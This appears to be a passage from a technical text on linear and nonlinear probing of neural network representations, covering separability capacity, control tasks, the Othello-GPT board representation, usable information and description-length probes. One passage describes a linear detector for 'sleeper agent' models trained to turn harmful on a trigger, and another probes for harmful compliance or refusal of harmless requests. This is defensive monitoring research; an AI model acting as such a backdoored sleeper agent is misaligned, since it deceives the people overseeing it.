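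| Examples per feature | Separable share, N = 100 | Separable share, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 1.9 | 77% | 99% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 2.2 | 9% | about 0.001% |

Many language models have 4,096 units in the residual stream, so a linear probe on one of their layers could perfectly fit almost any random two-class labelling of 7,500 examples. In that case, training accuracy is no evidence about the representation. Accuracy on new examples is still evidence, because a probe fitted to random labels would be right only half the time on them. For this reason, Alain and Bengio prefer validation loss to training loss and recommend reducing the number of features when a layer has very many.

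### The capacity of object manifolds

Cover's formula gives the same answer for every set of points in general position, so it cannot distinguish a layer that groups images by class from one that scatters them. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extends the question from single points to object manifolds, each of which is the set of all representations a layer produces for one object or class. Suppose a layer has N units and the analyst assigns each of P manifolds to one of two groups at random. The manifold capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can separate the two groups with high probability.

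If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's formula. At the other extreme, each manifold could be an unbounded flat space of D dimensions. A hyperplane can keep such a space on one side only by running parallel to all D of its directions. Doing this for P manifolds uses up PD dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives

α = P/N = 1 / (D + 1/2).

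Real classes have a limited size and lie between these extremes. For balls of radius R in D dimensions, where D is large and R is small, *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) shows that the capacity is close to that of points which must keep a margin of R√D from the hyperplane. For points with margin κ, the formula that Chung and colleagues use works out to

1/α = (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. With κ = 0 this gives a capacity of 2, and with κ = 1 it gives about 0.52. The following values are for a layer with 1,000 units, with the radius measured relative to the distance between the origin and the centre of the ball:

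| Each class is | Capacity | Classes the layer can separate |
|---|---|---|
| A single point | 2 | 2,000 |
| A ball of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions | about 0.52 | about 520 |
| An unbounded flat space of 10 dimensions | 0.095 | 95 |
| An unbounded flat space of 100 dimensions | 0.010 | about 10 |

A class can therefore vary in many directions and remain easy to separate, provided that it varies only a little in each.

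For manifolds that are not balls, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension using anchor points. Each manifold contributes at most one anchor point to a separating hyperplane, and together these points fix the hyperplane's position. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds' labels or positions change. The effective radius measures how far the anchor points spread relative to the distances between manifolds, and the effective dimension measures how many directions they spread in. Balls with this radius and dimension have nearly the same capacity as the original manifolds.

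*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied this theory to image classifiers. In AlexNet, the effective dimension of ImageNet classes fell from more than 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the final feature layer, and their effective radius shrank from over 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity in the pixels was about the same as for randomly grouped images, but in the last layers it was about ten times that baseline. An untrained network showed very little improvement, and the trained network showed none when the images were shuffled between classes.

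They also estimated how much the changes in dimension and radius each contributed to the increase in capacity, and found that the lower dimension was the main reason. Balls with each layer's measured dimension but the pixel layer's radius had about 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Balls with each layer's measured radius but the pixel layer's dimension gained little capacity.

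Capacity can distinguish two layers on which a probe is equally accurate, because it measures how many more classes each layer could separate. But it averages over random groupings of the classes, so it does not show whether one particular property is readable. Cohen and colleagues note that average capacity falls if similar classes lie close together, even though this may help with some specific groupings. The theory also does not predict how well a hyperplane fitted to a sample of each class would classify new members, a question that *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* leaves open.

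### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on new examples rules out memorisation of individual examples, but not memorisation of something the training and test data share. In text, the same words appear in both, so a probe could identify each word from its activations and output the label that word usually had in training, even if the network does not represent the property being probed.

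Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise a tag for each word. Their main experiment used part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's tag, so on new sentences it can succeed only with words it saw in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

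They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, using about 40,000 sentences of annotated English:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

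The linear probe and the probe with one large hidden layer predict real part-of-speech tags almost equally accurately. The hidden-layer probe can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe learned to predict random tags with 71.2% accuracy.

High accuracy on the control task shows that a probe could have memorised words, but not that it did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorisation in the probes' errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe with a hidden layer detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself.

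Some common methods of restricting a probe did little to improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early made little difference on part-of-speech tagging. Both methods are meant to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorising a label for each word works equally well on both sets, so it creates no gap. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and using a well-chosen amount of weight decay also helped.

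The results differed on a second task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Training on fewer sentences reduced accuracy considerably, and early stopping made the probes with hidden layers more selective. Dropout raised the selectivity of a bilinear probe, which extends a linear probe to pairs of words, from 6.6 to 16.7.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Hewitt and Liang applied the linear part-of-speech probe to both of ELMo's recurrent layers and to an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's word vectors as input:

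| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First ELMo layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second ELMo layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech are most accurate on the first layer, and barely more accurate on the second layer than on an untrained one, but they are most selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on what the network has computed from context. They describe the second layer's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes and both tasks, but in their own figures the bilinear probe's selectivity on the grammatical dependency task was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

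### Are random labels a fair baseline?

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random and the network cannot have encoded them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 by comparing two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method gives GPT-2 a trained sequence of vectors, followed by the sentence and the word to label, and reads the answer from the model's next-token prediction. They ran all three methods on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

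| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, so it appears to memorise the most. But on the untrained model it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which is right 12.6% of the time, so it appears to learn the least by itself.

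Li and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that every method did much worse on random tags when the model was untrained. If the probe alone had learned the control task, replacing the model's weights with untrained ones should have made little difference. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

This objection refutes the claim that control accuracy measures the probe alone, but the baseline is still useful. To learn random tags, a probe has to recognise each word, and a trained network can make words easier to recognise. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo layers relies on such differences between representations. Control accuracy still shows how well a given probe could do on a given layer by using word identity, the alternative explanation the analyst wants to rule out. It is less suited to ranking probing methods by how much they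 learn on their own.

A control task is also useful only if it targets the right shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed two controls for a case where the likely shortcut was position, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two language models solve problems step by step and saved the hidden state at every token. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe had to predict this from the saved state alone.

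States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how early a state was. The first control gives all states at the same position one random label, which tests whether the probe can recognise positions. The second shuffles the real outcomes among the states at each position, so every position keeps its true success rate but the outcomes no longer match their original states. This measures how well a probe can do the real task from position alone.

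Mehrafarin and Konstas report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks with the real labels, 0.615 with the first control and 0.552 with the second. Position therefore explains little of the probe's success.

A probe could still beat the second control by just recognising easy questions, without detecting anything specific to an individual state. This is because the control shuffles outcomes between questions, which also removes any difference in difficulty between them. Shuffling outcomes among the states of each question would test for this shortcut.

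The same study shows that an accurate probe's weights may not point in the direction along which the classes differ. Suppose one unit outputs a signal plus noise, and another outputs only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the class averages differ only in the first unit. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama, correcting the weights for correlations between units gave a direction nearly identical to the difference between the class averages. The median cosine similarity between the original weights and this corrected direction was only 0.30.

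### Baselines for a probe result

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. One of Li and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether two expressions in a sentence refer to the same thing. A linear probe on GPT-2 was right 81.2% of the time, about three points better than the 78.3% from always giving the more common answer. Comparing the probe with random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, makes the gain look much larger.

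The analyst should also train the same kind of probe on the raw input as a baseline. In Alain and Bengio's digit experiment, a linear classifier was already 92% accurate on the pixels, so only the improvement beyond that can be due to the network. For text, the baseline is a probe that receives only the identity of each word. If the probes have very different numbers of features, the comparison should account for that.

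Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of the improvement requires learning. Random layers raised the digit probes' accuracy from 92% to 98%, so 98% on the trained network would not show that it had learned anything. The comparison can depend on how much data the probe is trained on. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which probes on trained and untrained recurrent networks had almost the same part-of-speech accuracy. When the researchers reduced the probe's training set, the trained networks were clearly better. With plenty of data, a probe can learn the tags of most words from either network.

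Control labels test for a particular shortcut, so the analyst has to decide which shortcut the probe might use. A probe of words might rely on each word's identity, and a probe of reasoning steps might rely on each step's position.

Held-out data must be independent of the training data in whatever way matters for the claim. Mehrafarin and Konstas had an average of 185 states per question for Llama, and states from the same question are strongly correlated, so they put all the states from each question in either the training set or the test set. Splitting the states at random would have put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. They chose the strength of the probe's regularisation without using the test questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends repeating a probe with different random seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as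 the best layer.

The baselines a probe needs also depend on its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears. The detector's direction came from pairs of prompts containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. For a warning system, it matters little whether an untrained network would have done as well, because the aim is to catch the behaviour, not to explain how the model represents it. Testing on inputs unlike the training examples is still essential, because the system has to work on triggers nobody has seen before.

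## Comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones

If a layer contains a property in a form that no affine map can read, a linear probe will miss it, but a more flexible probe may find it. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, on the same activations and the same held-out data, can therefore reflect nonlinear encoding, but it is hard to interpret because a flexible probe can also compute a property that the network never represented.

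### The gap on four points

The smallest case with a gap is the earlier two-unit layer, where the label is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is on, a rule known as XOR. A linear probe gives each point a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts 1 if the score is positive. For any weights,

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0),

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A perfect probe would need a negative sum on the left and a positive one on the right, so no linear probe gets all four points right. The rule x₁ + x₂ > ½ fails only on (1, 1), so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

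Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does worse than this. When the weights and bias are zero, the probe assigns a probability of ½ to every point. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w₁ is proportional to the sum of (p − y)x₁ over the points, where p is the predicted probability and y the label. Only (1, 0) and (1, 1) contribute, and their terms, −½ and +½, cancel. The slopes for w₂ and b are also zero. Since the cross-entropy is convex, this is its global minimum, and the fitted probe does no better than chance. Weights that classified three points correctly would raise the loss on the fourth by more than they lowered it on the other three combined.

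Adding the product term x₁x₂ raises the probe's accuracy to 100%, because the label equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. That is 25 points above the best linear rule and 50 points above the fitted one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports the same test with the two values embedded at random in 64 dimensions. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and the quadratic probe was perfect.

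The layer holds x₁ and x₂, each on its own unit, and the probe combined them, so the perfect score does not mean that the layer represents XOR. A network would produce the same gap whether it stored the property in a nonlinear form or stored only the variables needed to compute it.

### The Othello board

The Othello network shows how easily researchers can confuse these two explanations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played and had to predict a legal next move. Its error rate was 0.01%. Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy, because a model trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

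The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer with ReLU activations.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The gap was almost 19 points on the trained network and about 1 point on the untrained one, so the nonlinear probe was evidently not computing the board from the moves by itself. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. They concluded that Othello-GPT had a nonlinear representation of the board.

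Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives accuracy at four of the eight positions they probed, where 0 is the earliest:

| Probe | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 3 | Position 6 |
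|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

At all eight positions, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was more accurate than the nonlinear probe for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and reported that linear probes worked even on a single-layer model.

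The two sets of labels are related by XOR. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is then t × m. Even if a layer represents t and m as separate directions, no linear probe can recover their product over all moves. On black's turns alone, t is constant, so colour is linear in the activations. Neel Nanda's blog post about the discovery, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes training separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and each was almost the negative of the other.

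Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe extracted t and m and multiplied them. Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both studies, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

The test on the untrained network could not have revealed the problem. An untrained network does not compute which discs belong to which player, so a nonlinear probe has nothing useful to combine. A large gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes on the trained network and a small one on the untrained network show that training produced something relevant to the property, but not that the network stores the property in nonlinear form.

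The interventions did not distinguish the two explanations either. Nanda and colleagues changed the ownership of a disc by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, then counted how many of the model's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without any edit, 0.10 with the added direction, and 0.12 with the earlier gradient-based edits. Other evidence does favour the linear account. For example, some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as a model that tracks "mine" and "yours" would need.

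One baseline in the newer study looks unreliable. Linear probes on an untrained network were 71–73% accurate in the original study but only 34–37% accurate in the newer one, which is worse than the roughly 53% they would get by always answering "empty". The comparison between the two sets of labels does not depend on this baseline.

### Which variable is the natural one?

One could object that changing the labels until a linear probe succeeds makes the claim of linearity impossible to refute, because any unit linearly represents whatever function of the input it computes. Ownership is also not inherently simpler than colour. Since colour is t × m, ownership is t × colour, and ownership would be the nonlinear property in a network that stored colour and turn.

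Nanda and colleagues accept part of this objection. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit that outputs the squared distance between two objects. An analyst could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

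In Othello, there are reasons besides the probe's success to prefer disc ownership to disc colour. The model plays both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so one set of rules for "mine" and "yours" covers both players. A variable chosen only because it made a probe succeed would lack this support. When a linear probe fails, an analyst should therefore try other variables that would be useful for the network's task, and report the ones that failed as well as the one that worked.

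### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the worry that a flexible probe might learn the task itself. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. No probe can do better than this remaining uncertainty, so a probe's cross-entropy H_q(T | R) is always at least as large. Therefore,

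I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. No probe could learn to extract information that isn't in the representation.

They applied this to part-of-speech tags and BERT, a transformer language model. For English, the tags had an uncertainty of 3.61 bits, and the best of 50 probes reduced it to 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tags. Probes given only a fixed vector for each word, regardless of context, left 0.39 bits of uncertainty.

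In six of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues tested, the probes left slightly more uncertainty with BERT's vectors than with the fixed word vectors. But BERT's vector for a word in context also determines which word it is, so it must contain at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. Even a search for the strongest probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to learn.

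A theorem by Pimentel and colleagues shows why total information cannot measure linearity. If BERT never gives two different contexts the same vector, then in principle one can recover the sentence from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same is true of any layer that keeps all inputs distinct, even one with random weights, so a perfect probe would give the same result for all of them. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers define "ease of extraction" instead.

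### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one such definition. They restrict the observer to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve,

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[ −log f[x](y) ], over all f in V,

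where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the value y after seeing x. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, it is the variance that linear regression explains. The 61% of the variance in compass heading that an affine readout could explain is therefore a measure of linearly usable information.

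In the XOR example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Logistic regression cannot reduce it, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. With the product term, the usable information is 1 bit. The probe gap is then the difference in usable information between the two probe families, measured in bits. It cannot be negative if the larger family contains the smaller one.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Just as decryption makes the message's information usable, a ReLU layer that makes XOR linearly readable raises the linearly usable information from 0 bits to 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)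 notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating usable information from a sample is smaller for simpler families. For linear predictors with bounded weights, it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. With little data, a flexible probe may overfit, which can make the measured gap too small or even negative.

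The definition doesn't specify which family of probes to compare with the linear one. The gap between linear and quadratic probes can be zero even when the gap between linear probes and large neural networks is wide, so a reported gap is meaningful only if both families are named.

### The price of a probe

Another approach, description length, allows flexible probes but penalizes their complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains this with two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ. Only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress the labels, but Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to communicate it count towards the total.

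They calculate the cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation E is over weights drawn from β. KL(β ‖ α) measures, in bits, how far training moved the weights. The other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels given the probe.

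The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels uncompressed, which costs t₁ log₂ K bits for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. If θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations).

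Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes, and Alice sends the first 100 using 100 bits. If one probe needs 0.5 bits for each of the next 100 labels and 0.1 bits for each of the last 800, the total is 100 + 50 + 80 = 230 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might need 0.9 bits and 0.4 bits per label instead, for a total of 100 + 90 + 320 = 510 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all the labels.

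Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using the probe with two large hidden layers that had shown poor selectivity. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before any context, and the code lengths are for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
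| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational code, which removes unnecessary units during training, gave similar totals. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length also depended less on the probe's design than accuracy did. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

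Code length also separated trained from untrained networks. In another part-of-speech experiment, replacing ELMo's contextual layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

To apply this to linearity, an analyst could compare the total code lengths of a linear and a nonlinear probe. If the nonlinear probe gives a shorter code despite its greater complexity, the layer contains a regularity that the linear probe missed. This would rule out memorisation but probably not the Othello mistake, because multiplying two clearly stored features is a simple rule that would add little to the code length.

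The penalty also depends on the coordinates of the representation. Multiplying one unit's output by 100 does not change the information in a layer, but it changes the size of the weight that a probe needs, and so changes the penalty on that weight under a fixed α.

### Probes that do not depend on coordinates

Lee and Kondor start from this dependence on coordinates. They ask which probes would work equally well on two networks that behave identically but use different internal coordinates. At the final layer, they can determine exactly how much the coordinates may differ. Let h be a network's final representation of an input and Λ the matrix that turns it into output scores, and let h* and Λ* be the same for another network with a final layer of the same width. If the two always give the same scores, then

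Λh = Λ*h*.

If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, solving for h* gives h* = Bh for a fixed matrix B. Swapping the two networks in this argument gives a matrix that maps h* back to h, so B is invertible as long as the representations span the whole space. If the output layer has constant terms, h* can also differ from h by a constant shift. The final representation is therefore determined only up to an invertible affine map.

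A family of probes is unaffected by this freedom if changing the coordinates of any probe in the family gives another probe in the family. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition, but probes restricted to a few chosen units do not, because B can spread each unit's signal over all the others. In one test, Lee and Kondor transferred quadratic probes through 20 random affine maps. Probes with all the quadratic terms reproduced their original predictions with errors of around 10⁻¹¹. Probes limited to the 50 product terms that had been most useful in the original coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

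Lee and Kondor also want probes to be shallow, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. They prove that for probes with a single continuous output, the only nonzero spaces that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. For example, in one variable, a space that contains x² must also contain (x + 1)² and (x − 1)². Combining these gives x and 1, so the space includes every quadratic. But if a space contains max(x, 0), it must also contain max(x − c, 0) for every c. Each of these functions bends at a different point, so none is a linear combination of the others, and the space cannot be finite-dimensional.

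Linear probes are thus the first step in a unique sequence, followed by quadratic probes, cubic probes and so on. The lowest degree of probe that can detect a property could serve as a graded measure of nonlinearity. On artificial tasks designed to require a probe of degree N, for N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, and probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

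A full quadratic probe on 4,096 units has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a much smaller version, the rank-1 quadratic probe,

f(h) = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c,

which has about 12,000. They tested it on agreement in number between subjects and verbs. A singular subject agrees with a singular verb and a plural subject with a plural verb, so this is the reverse of XOR. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical and other properties of single words, and then gave the 60 resulting scores for each subject–verb pair to three further probes. The results are AUROC values:

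| Language model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe scored lower than the rank-1 probe, even though the quadratic family includes every rank-1 probe. The lower scores must therefore come from training, and Lee and Kondor attribute them to overfitting.

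These gains are not evidence that the models encode agreement nonlinearly. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model never processed them together, and only the probe could have computed whether they agreed. The probe also received the scores of other probes, not raw activations. Linear and bilinear probes on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points below the rank-1 probe.

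For a monitoring system, it may not matter that the probe, rather than the model, computes the answer. Lee and Kondor also trained probes to detect when a model had complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, which is an XOR of risk and refusal. The rank-1 probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear probe on the same two scores.

The argument about coordinates applies only to the final layer, where a linear map produces the outputs. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could allow other families of probes. Lee and colleagues similarly object that researchers often cite other proofs about linear representations for middle layers, although those proofs cover only the last layer.

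The theorem's conclusion also depends heavily on its definition of "shallow", which requires the set of probes to fit into a finite-dimensional linear space. The theorem excludes ReLU probes with ten hidden units only because they fail this requirement. They keep their form under an affine change of coordinates, because the first layer can absorb the change. An analyst who is content to limit the number of hidden units therefore has no reason from symmetry alone to prefer polynomials.

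### Linear storage without linear access

A linear probe may fail to read a feature even when the network stores it as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

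The difference matters when there are more features than units, since the directions cannot then all be perpendicular. The readout for feature i is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other features j,

and the sum is interference from the other features. If each strength is at most 1, at most k features are active at once and the readout must be accurate to within ε, it is enough to keep each product bᵢ·aⱼ below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have products of about 1/√d, so d must grow roughly as (k/ε)².

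Garg and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth is nearly unavoidable. For a fixed accuracy, a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) units to recover m features when k are active at once, and on the order of k² log m units are enough. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of k log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing. It looks for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activations. If ten times as many features are active at once, the nonlinear decoder needs roughly ten times as many units and a linear one needs roughly a hundred times as many.

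In both cases, the number of features can be exponentially larger than the number of units, as long as few are active at once. Adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe does not help much, because the lower bound still applies when the probe only has to classify each feature as present or absent.

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes could therefore come from interference between features that the network stores linearly. One test would be to repeat the comparison on inputs with fewer active features, where interference should be weaker and the gap smaller. The bounds also assume that every feature must be readable for every allowed combination of features, so a probe for one common feature on ordinary text could succeed with far fewer units.

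### When causal tests succeed too easily

Interventions are the usual way to check that a network uses what a probe finds, but they face the same problem if the analyst allows nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst chooses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The analyst then runs the network on two inputs, replaces the assigned coordinates in one run with their values from the other, converts back with the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

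Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that leads to it. A flexible enough φ can then identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself, and its inverse can select activations that produce the desired output, so the network needs to contribute almost nothing.

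Their experiments show that trained maps can achieve this in practice. On a task that involves checking whether pairs of objects are equal, nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. Earlier work with linear maps had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

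They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% in models with random weights, and they also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

A successful nonlinear intervention is therefore weak evidence unless the same kind of map fails on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. The complexity of the map thus helped distinguish trained from untrained models even when its accuracy did not.

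## How well a linear map predicts the next layer

The kind of regression that probes use to predict labels can also predict a network's activations at one layer from those at the layer before. Its error then measures how far the map between the two layers is from affine. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a layer's output, and in transformers the most obvious choice makes almost any layer look linear.

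### The shared recipe

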